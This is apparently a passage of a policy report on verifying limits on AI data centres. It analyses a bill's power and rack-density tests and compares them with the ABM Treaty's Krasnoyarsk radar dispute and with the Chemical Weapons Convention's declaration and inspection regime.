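The first test covers both training and inference, so nobody would have to tell the two apart, but it contains no number and the bill doesn't define "at scale". The chatbot company's 10,000 H100s would draw between 10 and 15 megawatts, which is below the power threshold. Whether the company could add another hall would therefore depend on whether running a popular chatbot on 10,000 chips counts as operating a model at scale, which it probably does. A hospital with 200 chips would find it harder to predict whether the test covers it.

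Although the second test uses the word "designed", it refers to what the wiring and cooling can do, which an electrician could check, rather than to purpose, as the test for gaming cards does. Dense racks and liquid cooling are typical of AI sites because the chips are hot and work best close together, but other facilities use them too. A 30-megawatt Bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in liquid would be an "artificial intelligence data center" under the bill even if it had never run an AI model, and so would a large physics supercomputer. An air-cooled 100-megawatt site full of ordinary web servers, at 8 kilowatts a rack, would not meet the definition.

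Because the bill is a ban, it would stop the physics laboratory from upgrading its machine until Congress agreed on AI and employment, which might take a very long time.

Designers could also work around the rack test by spreading servers across more racks. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and NVIDIA recommends four to a rack, for a total of about 40 kilowatts. With only one air-cooled server in each rack, an owner could exceed 20 megawatts without meeting the capability test, but would need a much bigger building and longer cables. The use test would probably still cover the site once it was running AI models, so each test can catch sites that the other misses. At the planning stage, before the building is in use, the owner would have a better argument that it isn't covered.

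Conversions raise a similar difficulty. If the owner of the web-server site wants to install liquid cooling, the bill's ban on upgrading AI data centres may not apply, because the site is not an AI data centre until the upgrade is finished. A court might treat the work as building a new AI data centre, which the bill also bars, but the text is unclear on this.

The bill defines computing hardware broadly enough to include any product with an integrated circuit, even a pocket calculator. It forbids exporting this hardware to countries without comparable laws, but only for use in AI data centres or in training or deploying models at scale. Category 3A090, by contrast, covers a narrow range of chips and depends little on what the buyer does with them.

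### Power as a measure of capability

Power is a useful criterion for people drafting rules because utilities already measure it, a large grid connection is difficult to hide, and officials can read a facility's planned power use in a permit application years before any chips arrive. The bill would also let the Secretary of Energy demand records and conduct inspections.

To convert power into computing, one has to assume how much each chip needs, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. At 1.5 kilowatts for a chip of the H100's class, the bill's line works out at

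20,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 13,300 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip would give 20,000 chips at 20 megawatts. Even the lower number of chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two days at 16-bit precision and half the rated speed, and 10^26 FLOP in about six months. A 20-megawatt threshold would therefore be far too high to enforce the draft treaty's limit on training, though the bill has no such limit and aims at other harms as well.

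The conversion also changes with every generation of chips. The next table shows what a site could do with the same 20 megawatts if computing per watt rises by 40 per cent a year, which is close to the recent pace.

| Years after the H100-class estimate | H100-equivalents in 20 megawatts | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,300 | 176 days |
| 2 | 26,100 | 90 days |
| 4 | 51,200 | 46 days |
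| 6 | 100,400 | 23 days |

After six years, a site just under the limit would have almost as much computing capacity as the clusters that Executive Order 14110 was written to find. A limit in megawatts keeps applying to buildings of the same size, while the amount of computing that fits under it grows. A limit in FLOP/s, such as Aguirre's, has the opposite problem, because it applies to smaller and smaller machines over time.

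Congress could lower the 20-megawatt threshold every few years to compensate, but the rule would then cover more Bitcoin mines, laboratories and ordinary server halls that had become no more dangerous. Counting the chips would avoid that problem but would require someone to enter the facility.

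## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the missile defences of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, for 30 years. It gave neither side the right to enter the other's sites. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's. The negotiators therefore wanted rules about radars that an analyst could apply to a photograph. They wrote some, but also made an exception for radars with a harmless purpose. In the 1980s the two governments argued for six years over whether a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, qualified for the exception.

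According to the commentary published with the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the treaty was meant to ensure that each country's retaliatory missiles could get through. A government that can't stop retaliation has a strong reason not to attack first. Each side could defend two areas (later one), with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each. Article I banned a defence of the whole country and also "a base for such a defense".

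Large radars matter most to that last ban. A staff paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, sent to President Reagan in July 1988, explains that they take years to build, so their construction warns the other side that a nationwide defence may be coming. Building the radars therefore takes up much of the breakout time.

### One radar, several jobs

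A large phased-array radar has a fixed face covered with small antennas and steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it can follow many objects at once. It can warn a government of incoming warheads, help estimate the size of the attack, and measure satellites' orbits. It may also be able to track warheads precisely enough to help direct interceptors towards them, which is called battle management. In an August 1987 answer, now among declassified CIA files, American officials explained that all such radars can track large numbers of objects accurately. Whether one could contribute to battle management depends on where it stands and which way it faces.

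The Soviet Union combined these jobs. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the first Soviet warning radars to designs for tracking satellites. In the 1970s Soviet engineers connected the missile-defence radars around Moscow to the warning network, and planners wanted the next warning radars to track satellites too. A radar's owner could therefore describe one of its jobs truthfully and leave out another.

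### How the treaty tested a radar

Four provisions of the treaty and its accompanying statements could apply to a large radar.

| Provision | What it restricts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Article II | Radars "constructed and deployed for an ABM role" or of a type tested in that role | Purpose or past use |
| Article VI(a) | Giving other equipment the capability to counter strategic missiles, or testing it for that | Capability and use |
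| Article VI(b) | New early-warning radars, unless they stand on the country's edge and face outward | Purpose, then location and direction |
| Agreed Statement F | Phased-array radars above a set size | Capability, with exceptions for purpose |

Article II defines an ABM radar by what its owner built it to do, but it also covers any radar of a type that the owner has tested against missiles. The two countries later spelled this out in the *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, which came from the Standing Consultative Commission, their forum for disputes. A radar counts as tested if, for example, it has tracked a missile and guided an interceptor towards it, even if the interceptor missed. One such trial would bring every radar of that design under the limits. But the commission exempted radars for early warning, satellite tracking and verification, so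 this rule left out most of the other large radars that could help a nationwide defence.

Agreed Statement F supplies a number. The delegations initialled it on the day they signed the treaty, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) reprints it. It limits a phased-array radar's "potential" to three million watt-square-metres, where

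potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

The figure describes a missile-defence radar that the United States was then building in North Dakota. By Podvig's figures, the type of radar that the Soviet Union chose for Krasnoyarsk had a transmitting antenna of about 30 by 40 metres. It would reach the limit at

3,000,000 ÷ (30 × 40) = 2,500 watts

which is about what an electric kettle uses. A radar that has to detect warheads thousands of kilometres away needs far more. The State Department (1972) justified the limit on the ground that phased-array radars above a certain potential have "an inherent capacity for ABM use", even if their owners deploy them for air defence or air traffic control.

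Up to this point Statement F is a capability-based rule. It then exempts radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" and those that help to verify compliance, and it doesn't limit the size, number or location of these radars. Both countries had legitimate uses for such radars, but neither had to ask the other before claiming an exemption. A government could therefore build a large radar before explaining its purpose, unlike a developer seeking an exception under the draft AI treaty.

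Article VI(b) requires early-warning radars, which are also exempt from the size limit, to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The State Department explained that this would minimise their usefulness for defending the interior. A radar on the coast can detect approaching warheads but loses track of them once they pass overhead towards a city inland. The placement hinders missile defence but hardly affects early warning, much as slow links between groups of chips hinder training a model but not running a chatbot. Anyone with a map and a good photograph can check the placement.

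However, the rule covered only radars "for early warning". A very large radar in the middle of Siberia was therefore illegal if it was meant to warn of an attack, but could be legal if it was meant to track satellites.

### A radar 760 kilometres inland

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan that included a radar near Krasnoyarsk, to cover a gap in its warning network to the north-east. The treaty required a warning radar for that direction to be on the remote north-eastern coast.

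American analysts identified the site in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), named after a nearby place, estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years before that. The receiver building would be 86 metres high when finished, but cloud and the long Siberian nights had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

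The analysts concluded that the radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across eastern Siberia. They also measured how far its antennas tilted back and compared the angle with those of other Soviet radars.

| Soviet radars | Angle of the antennas | Function, in the analysts' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 20° | Early warning |
| Older warning radars | 20° | Early warning |
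| Older satellite-tracking radars | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° in combination | Tracking satellites |
| Two sites near Moscow | 25° | Battle management |
| Pushkino, near Moscow | 30° | Guiding interceptors |

The Soviet government maintained that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. Its angle was evidence against this, because a radar for tracking satellites should be able to see across the whole sky, and this one had a single fixed view close to the horizon. The angle was weaker evidence against a battle management role, since it differed by only five degrees from the angles of the radars at the two sites near Moscow.

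The Soviet explanation was also partly true. Podvig writes that the radar would certainly have tracked satellites, but he argues that it still counted as a warning radar because it was the same type as those at Pechora and Gabala, which the Soviet Union had built for early warning. Statement F doesn't specify whether tracking satellites must be a radar's only purpose, its main purpose or just one of several. The negotiators of the blinding-laser protocol found a similar ambiguity in "specifically designed" and resolved it in the protocol's text.

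### What the Americans had to prove

American officials disagreed about the radar's purpose. In 1986 The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* reported that CIA officials thought it could provide early warning, but that its data could also feed an ABM system. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called such radars the foundation of any territorial defence. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan in 1988 that the radar was probably for battle management. They cited its high power and its position near missile fields, and argued that building it so far inland had reduced warning time by at least six minutes.

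Those six minutes are the senators' best evidence, because a country that wanted only warning would normally put its radar as far forward as possible. But such a country might also accept less warning to avoid building on a remote Arctic coast. That explanation better fits Russia's later decision to build a new early-warning radar in the same area. The new radar began combat duty in December 2017, long after the treaty had ended.

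Article VI(b) made most of this argument unnecessary. The Americans had good evidence that Krasnoyarsk was a warning radar, and a warning radar in that location, facing that direction, violated the article. They didn't have to prove that the Soviet Union was planning a nationwide defence.

At least one Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, applied the rule in the same way. In an internal note of December 24, 1986, since published by George Washington University, he acknowledged that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into Soviet territory. He added that the Americans had received numerous explanations about the control of space and disputed them. Outsiders could also check the radar's location. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World*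 (1987). The Soviet government still used the purpose exception as a public defence for years after Katayev's note.

### Members of Congress visit the site

In September 1987 three Democratic members of Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, returned from the first Western visit to the radar. They had spent four hours there with their staff and two scientists, taken about 1,000 photographs and collected samples of concrete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they found the construction shoddy and at least two years from completion. They saw none of the reinforcement against a nuclear blast that they would have expected in a missile-defence radar, and concluded that the site did not violate the treaty at that time.

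The missing reinforcement was useful evidence that the radar was not meant for battle management. American negotiators had also treated protection as a sign of purpose when they warned in 1970 that they would regard more anti-aircraft missiles around existing Soviet warning radars as inconsistent with an agreement. But the radar was still too far from the border to comply with the treaty, and the State Department repeated that only dismantling it would resolve the violation.

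According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, the delegation also argued that an unfinished radar was not yet "deployed". The treaty's text gave this argument some support, because Article VI(b) bans deploying warning radars in the wrong place, while only Article II's list of ABM components expressly includes those under construction. But if the ban applied only to finished radars, the other side would lose the years of warning that made radars worth limiting. A rule on AI data centres that covered only clusters already in operation would have the same defect.

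### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet government complained in turn that the United States was modernising its early-warning stations at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with phased-array radars. Neither station is on the edge of American territory. In 1972 the State Department had told President Nixon that Article VI would prevent new warning radars in other countries but would not affect existing ones. The dispute was therefore about whether a new radar at an old station was a new deployment or an improvement to an existing one. Article VII expressly permits modernisation of ABM systems, but the treaty has no such clause for warning radars.

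The governments disagreed about what Article VI(b) meant by radars deployed "in the future", not about where the stations were, so measurements couldn't settle the dispute. The Soviet complaint deserved a serious answer, since a replacement can be far more capable than the equipment it replaces. If a limit on AI computing exempted existing data centres, governments could have the same argument each time an owner installed new chips.

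### The Soviet admission

The Soviet government at first demanded that the United States dismantle the radars at Thule and Fylingdales in return for dismantling the one at Krasnoyarsk. It said it had halted construction in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported in July 1988 that a Soviet official, Karpov, had offered to dismantle the radar and had not mentioned the two Western stations. He still insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. Soviet officials also proposed turning the site into a research centre.

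Reagan's advisers were meanwhile debating whether to call the radar a material breach, which would entitle the United States to suspend some or all of the treaty. Most thought it qualified, but some advised against declaring a breach because no agency wanted to suspend anything and a declaration without a response might look weak. Under every option the staff prepared, the United States would refuse, as a penalty, to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union resolved the violation.

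In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state that Moscow would dismantle the radar completely. A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported. He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled them. Katayev's note weakens that excuse, because it shows that the information was available inside the government almost three years earlier. The Soviet Union later dismantled the radar.

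The radar's location was already much of the evidence against it in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. The delay did little military harm because the radar never went into operation. The treaty's location rule suited a radar that took many years to build and could not be turned to face another direction. A data centre that could finish a prohibited training run in two days would be done long before a similar dispute was settled.

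The negotiators could have avoided most of the dispute by applying the border rule to every large phased-array radar, whatever its stated purpose, but that would have ruled out some genuine satellite-tracking radars. A less restrictive solution would have been to require each country to submit its plans for a satellite-tracking radar before construction, and to design the radar with several antenna angles or some other feature that made it poor at the prohibited jobs. Anyone who wants to exempt scientific computing from a limit on AI clusters faces the same choice, except that a physics laboratory's H100s have no physical feature comparable to a fixed antenna angle that would make them poor at the restricted work.

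### The 1997 demarcation agreements

Article VI(a) caused a separate dispute after the Cold War. It bans giving other systems the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, but the treaty allows theatre missile defences, which counter shorter-range missiles. An interceptor that can hit a medium-range missile may have some chance against a strategic one, and Article VI(a) gives no figure for how much capability is prohibited. After a review of the treaty in 1993, the United States and Russia began negotiating a dividing line between theatre and strategic defences. Their foreign ministers signed the resulting agreements in New York in September 1997, according to documents collected by the Acronym Institute.

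The agreements largely replaced a judgement about capability with measurements of speed and range.

| Interceptor's top speed | Limits on target missiles in tests | Status of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km per second | Speed of 5 km per second, range of 3,500 km | Permitted if tests stay within the limits |
| Above 3 km per second | The same | Tests must stay within the limits, but this does not guarantee that the system is permitted |

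Warheads from intercontinental missiles travel at about 7 kilometres per second, so the permitted targets were much easier to hit. The limits relied on the assumption that armed forces are reluctant to depend on a weapon they have never tested against a realistic target. The limits also suited remote verification, because foreign sensors can often follow a missile test.

The dividing line was firm only for slower interceptors. The governments could not agree on a general rule for faster ones, so each would judge whether its own systems complied, subject to the test limits and a ban on basing such interceptors in space. Test limits also restrict only what a country has demonstrated. An interceptor might work against faster missiles than those used in its tests, particularly if engineers could use simulations to make up for the missing tests.

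The agreements never took effect. Many Republican senators opposed them, and President Clinton never sent them to the Senate for approval. Article XV of the ABM Treaty allowed either country to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. As Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records, President George W. Bush gave that notice on December 13, 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Bush wanted to build a national missile defence, which the treaty was meant to prevent, so a clearer test for radars or interceptors would not have kept the United States in the treaty.

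## Chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A satellite can show which way a large radar faces but not what a reactor inside a factory is making, and thousands of factories make toxic chemicals for ordinary customers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, therefore relies on declarations and on inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It has separate rules for chemicals, for plants with a weapons history and for the rest of industry.

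### The general purpose criterion

The convention bans countries from developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. Article II defines those weapons to include all toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them, except those "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

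A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Chlorine is one, so a waterworks may keep it only because treating water is a permitted purpose. An advantage of this broad definition is that the ban doesn't depend on a list. The Novichok nerve agent that killed Dawn Sturgess in England in 2018 was already a chemical weapon under the convention, although it wasn't added to the convention's lists until 2020.

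A more recent case involves epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives the organisation's view that any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

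### How quantity stands in for intention

A toxic chemical is a weapon if it fails either the purpose test or the test of types and quantities. An inspector who finds far too much of a chemical therefore doesn't have to work out what its owner intended. An army laboratory that says it needs sarin to test gas masks can justify a few grams, but not several tonnes. A plastics company can explain a large stock of phosgene, which it uses up in production, but not a stock of sarin.

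Inspectors can apply this test with ordinary business records. Suppose a company buys 40 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. Its ink sales account for 10 tonnes and its warehouse holds another 5, so the company has to explain the remaining 25. The method resembles compute accounting at a data centre, where inspectors look for chip-hours that the declared work doesn't explain.

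The test has no fixed number, unlike the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so governments can disagree about how much of a chemical is consistent with a purpose. It is also nearly useless for small amounts. A pharmacology laboratory could have good reasons to hold enough epibatidine to kill someone, so investigators would need other evidence of its purpose.

The records are often poor too. OPCW (2025) compared what exporting and importing countries had reported about the same shipments of listed chemicals. Of 807 transfers large enough to require declaration, 567 showed discrepancies. Most of these are probably clerical, but a real diversion would be hard to pick out among so many errors.

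The Convention's rule on tear gas depends on purpose, and nobody routinely checks that countries follow it. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 countries had declared that they held riot control agents. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) points out that these countries don't have to accept routine inspections of their stocks, so OPCW staff can't verify that only the police use them. By then laboratories had confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in three sets of samples that Ukraine collected along the front lines.

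### Plants designed, built or used for weapons

Article II also defines chemical weapons production facilities by what their equipment makes or was meant to make, mostly regardless of why the owner wanted the product. The definition relies mainly on Schedule 1, a list of chemicals such as sarin, VX and mustard gas that have few peaceful uses.

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "any equipment, as well as any building housing such equipment" | One production line brings in the building around it |
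| "designed, constructed or used" | Any one of the three is enough, so the definition covers a weapons plant that never opened and a pesticide plant that once made nerve agent |
| "at any time since 1 January 1946" | Closing the line or selling the site doesn't end the coverage |
| "final technological stage" | The definition reaches the step that produces the agent, not every supplier of ingredients |
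| "would contain, when the equipment is in operation" | Inspectors don't have to find the line running |
| Schedule 1 chemicals, or others that could serve as weapons and have no permitted use above 1 tonne a year in the country | A new agent can count before anyone adds it to a list |
| "For filling chemical weapons" | A site that only loads shells also counts |

This is stricter than the treaty exception the Soviet Union claimed for its radar near Krasnoyarsk. If the drawings show a production line for making tonnes of sarin, the owner can't avoid the definition by saying the sarin was for research.

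The convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility has three exemptions. The first covers facilities that can make less than 1 tonne a year. The second covers facilities where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, as long as it makes up no more than 3 per cent of the total product and the facility is subject to declaration and inspection. The third covers the single small-scale facility that each country may keep to make Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing protective equipment.

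The Convention defines a chemical weapons production facility by its design and past use, but it adds a capability test by exempting plants with a capacity under 1 tonne. Capacity means the amount of a specific chemical that the plant could make in a year with the process in use or planned. A line that could make 10 kilograms a day on 300 days a year has a capacity of 3 tonnes, so it isn't exempt even if it has run for only one day. The product of an exempt line is still a chemical weapon if its owner intends it as one. The owner would then have to destroy the product, but the equipment wouldn't count as a production facility.

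The test for laboratories is looser. Countries must also declare sites designed, built or used since 1946 "primarily for development of chemical weapons". A university department that did one small weapons project among many probably wouldn't meet that test, whereas a single production run is enough to bring a factory line under the rule for production facilities.

### Destruction and conversion

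A country with a chemical weapons production facility has to report detailed information about it, including every owner and operator since 1946 and the site's location down to the building number, according to OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. The country also has to close the facility within 90 days of joining the convention, let inspectors in and destroy it.

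Article V also lets a country ask to convert a facility to permitted work, but only in exceptional cases of compelling need. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than an ordinary factory that doesn't handle Schedule 1 chemicals. This standard is realistic because engineers can't make a working chemical plant permanently incapable of making anything dangerous. But it allows a converted plant to keep as much weapons potential as an ordinary factory, which is sometimes a lot.

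By the end of 2023 the OPCW had certified the destruction of 74 of the 97 declared facilities, which were in 14 countries, and the conversion of the other 23. The original deadline for conversions had passed before Libya joined in 2004, so the parties amended the rules in 2005 to allow later conversions. Inspectors visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024.

It is easier to justify destroying a plant because of its past than because of what it could make. The owner has already shown that the equipment is suited to weapons, or commissioned a design for that purpose, and a new promise about how the equipment will be used doesn't make it less suitable. However, a rule based on the past doesn't cover a company that has never made a weapon but decides to start next year.

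### Declarations from ordinary industry

Article VI of the convention lets companies make and trade toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but requires countries to declare plants whose work comes close enough to weapons production. The convention sorts most of the relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 contains chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals, such as phosgene, that companies make by the thousands of tonnes.

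A fourth category, called other chemical production facilities, covers plants that make carbon-based chemicals that are not on any of the lists. Countries declare these plants mainly because of what they could make. The tonnage that triggers a declaration is lower for products that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain at least one of these elements. A company that handles the elements is therefore likely to have equipment and skills useful for making such weapons.

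The table gives the annual amounts that trigger a declaration and an inspection. The figures for other facilities come from the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the inspection levels come from NACWC, the Indian government body that handles declarations.

| Category | Declare above | Open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
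| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other facilities, unlisted carbon-based chemicals in total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other facilities, one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 amounts cover processing and consumption as well as production, so the ink maker with 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol would have to declare its plant even though it buys the chemical rather than making it. For Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals, only producers have to declare their plants.

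This comes close to a two-part rule, because even a harmless plant has to be on the register. But the thresholds are set in tonnes rather than by what the equipment could do. In the fourth category, they depend on the previous year's output. Past output is easier to audit than a plant's potential, but it doesn't always reflect what the plant could produce.

The OPCW's figures show how many sites this covers. The last column is the number of sites open to inspection divided by the number of inspections in 2024.

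| Type of site | Declared, end of 2024 | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

The OPCW made more than two thirds of the visits to plants in the fourth category, which are included for reasons other than making a listed chemical. It made only 10 visits to Schedule 3 sites. One argument for this allocation is that a large phosgene plant usually makes one product all year, whereas many plants in the fourth category can switch between products.

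### A flexible pesticide plant

Suppose a plant has reactors and pipes that staff can rearrange to make different products. The plant makes an insecticide that contains phosphorus and a medicine ingredient that contains no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Neither product is listed in the Convention's schedules.

The insecticide is poisonous enough to count as a toxic chemical, so the general purpose criterion applies to it. Killing insects on farms is a permitted purpose, and invoices from farm suppliers show that the quantity is consistent with it. If the company filled artillery shells with the insecticide instead, it would be a chemical weapon.

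The plant isn't a chemical weapons production facility. Nobody designed, built or used it to make a Schedule 1 chemical, and the insecticide has a large legitimate market. Whether the reactors could make a nerve agent doesn't matter under this definition.

It matters under the industry rules only through tonnage. The table shows the plant over three years in which its sales change but its equipment stays the same.

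| Year | Insecticide | Medicine ingredient | Must be declared | Open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 tonnes | 100 tonnes | Yes, total above 200 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 tonnes | 60 tonnes | Yes, insecticide above 30 | No |
| 3 | 20 tonnes | 150 tonnes | No | No |

By the third year the plant has dropped off the register without losing any of its ability to make weapons. A threshold based on capacity would keep it on the register, but capacity is hard to define for a plant that can make dozens of chemicals at different speeds. Such a threshold would also add many small pharmaceutical and research plants to a register that inspectors already can't cover. Drafters of a limit on AI clusters have an easier job, because they can add up the chips' rated speeds without knowing how the chips were used last year.

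Suppose that in the fourth year the company secretly rearranges its reactors and spends a week making a nerve agent for weapons. The product is a chemical weapon. If the process could make at least a tonne a year, the line and its building have also become a chemical weapons production facility. The country would have to declare the facility, close it and either destroy it or get permission to convert it, even if the company went back to making insecticide the following week. These rules can be enforced only if somebody discovers what the company did.

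### The odds of an inspection

In the first year, when the pesticide plant is open to inspection, its chance of a visit is about 3 per cent. If it stayed in that category for 10 years and every plant had the same chance each year, the probability of at least one visit would be

1 − (1 − 137 ÷ 4,441)^10 ≈ 27 per cent

In practice, sites aren't equally likely to be drawn for inspection. When the OPCW has inspected a site under one category, it counts that site as already inspected in the random draw for others, so the site should be drawn less often. In 2011 the OPCW introduced an interim method for choosing among plants in the fourth category, and its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022) was still assessing that method.

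A visit may also reveal nothing. Inspectors give five days' notice for plants in the fourth category and may stay for only 24 hours unless the country agrees to more. In 2024, visits to these plants took about eight inspector-days each, and the OPCW took and analysed samples on only six of its 200 inspections across all of industry. The main purpose of a visit is to confirm that the plant matches its declaration and, above all, that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals.

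One reply is that inspections can deter a company without catching every cheat. A government that wanted to make weapons in a civilian factory would run some risk of exposure every year, and would need workers to stay silent when inspectors might meet them. Routine visits also help correct countries' declarations. In 2024 inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but on 108 of the 200 visits they recommended that the country add information to its declaration. Because of mistakes in declarations, three visits were to plants that shouldn't have been subject to inspection.

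Routine inspections go only to sites on the register, so the clean results provide little evidence about undeclared plants. The results are better evidence that the large companies on the register follow the rules, which is useful to their trading partners.

More inspections would help somewhat. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, and the number fell to about 80 during the pandemic. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*, OPCW members have agreed to return to 241 in 2027. If the OPCW spread the extra visits evenly, the average gap between inspections for the fourth category would fall from 32 years to about 27. Choosing plants by risk, for example by concentrating on flexible plants that handle phosphorus or fluorine, would probably help more than adding visits at random.

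### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The convention addresses undeclared plants through challenge inspections. Under Article IX, any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 member governments vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

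The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the area they asked to see, though they can watch vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Under a procedure called managed access, the host can also cover equipment or remove papers unrelated to the accusation. Five days might not be long enough to remove every trace from a chemical plant, but a large data centre could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less time.

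No country is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since 1997, and the OPCW recorded no requests in 2024. Critics think this shows that governments consider these inspections too risky to request. A government that requests one has to reveal some of what it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim innocence and might demand an inspection of its accuser in return.

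The OPCW's staff can't start an investigation themselves, as the Director-General stressed in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). He repeated the point in March 2026 about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, where no government had sent him a sufficiently substantiated request.

Syria is the hardest case for defenders of the system. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared 27 production facilities, and the OPCW has verified that all of them were destroyed (OPCW, 2026). But the government had left out much of its programme. Under questioning, it changed its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development sites and work on six more chemical agents. President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and just over a year later the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*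 reported that more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones might have been involved in the programme.

Defenders can point out that other governments did respond, through special decisions instead of challenge inspections. An OPCW team had questioned Syria's declaration since 2014 and never accepted it as complete. From 2016 the OPCW had a mandate to inspect two Syrian research centres twice a year, with access to every room, which is in some respects stronger than a single visit under managed access. The failure was therefore mostly in enforcement. The inspectors knew that the declaration was wrong, but they didn't know where everything was, and the Syrian government could obstruct them for more than a decade.

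Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors postponed their visit because the area wasn't safe, and asked the new Syrian authorities to protect the cylinders. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, officials told them that someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The British government has since welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in Syria in August 2026, in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

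The strongest remaining argument for challenge inspections is deterrence. A country that considers hiding a plant has to consider that a rival might request an inspection there, even if no rival has done so before. The OPCW helps keep this threat credible by training its staff for such inspections. But nobody can measure how many plants the threat has prevented, and it becomes less credible if governments suspect serious violations for years without requesting an inspection.

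### Smaller and more automated plants

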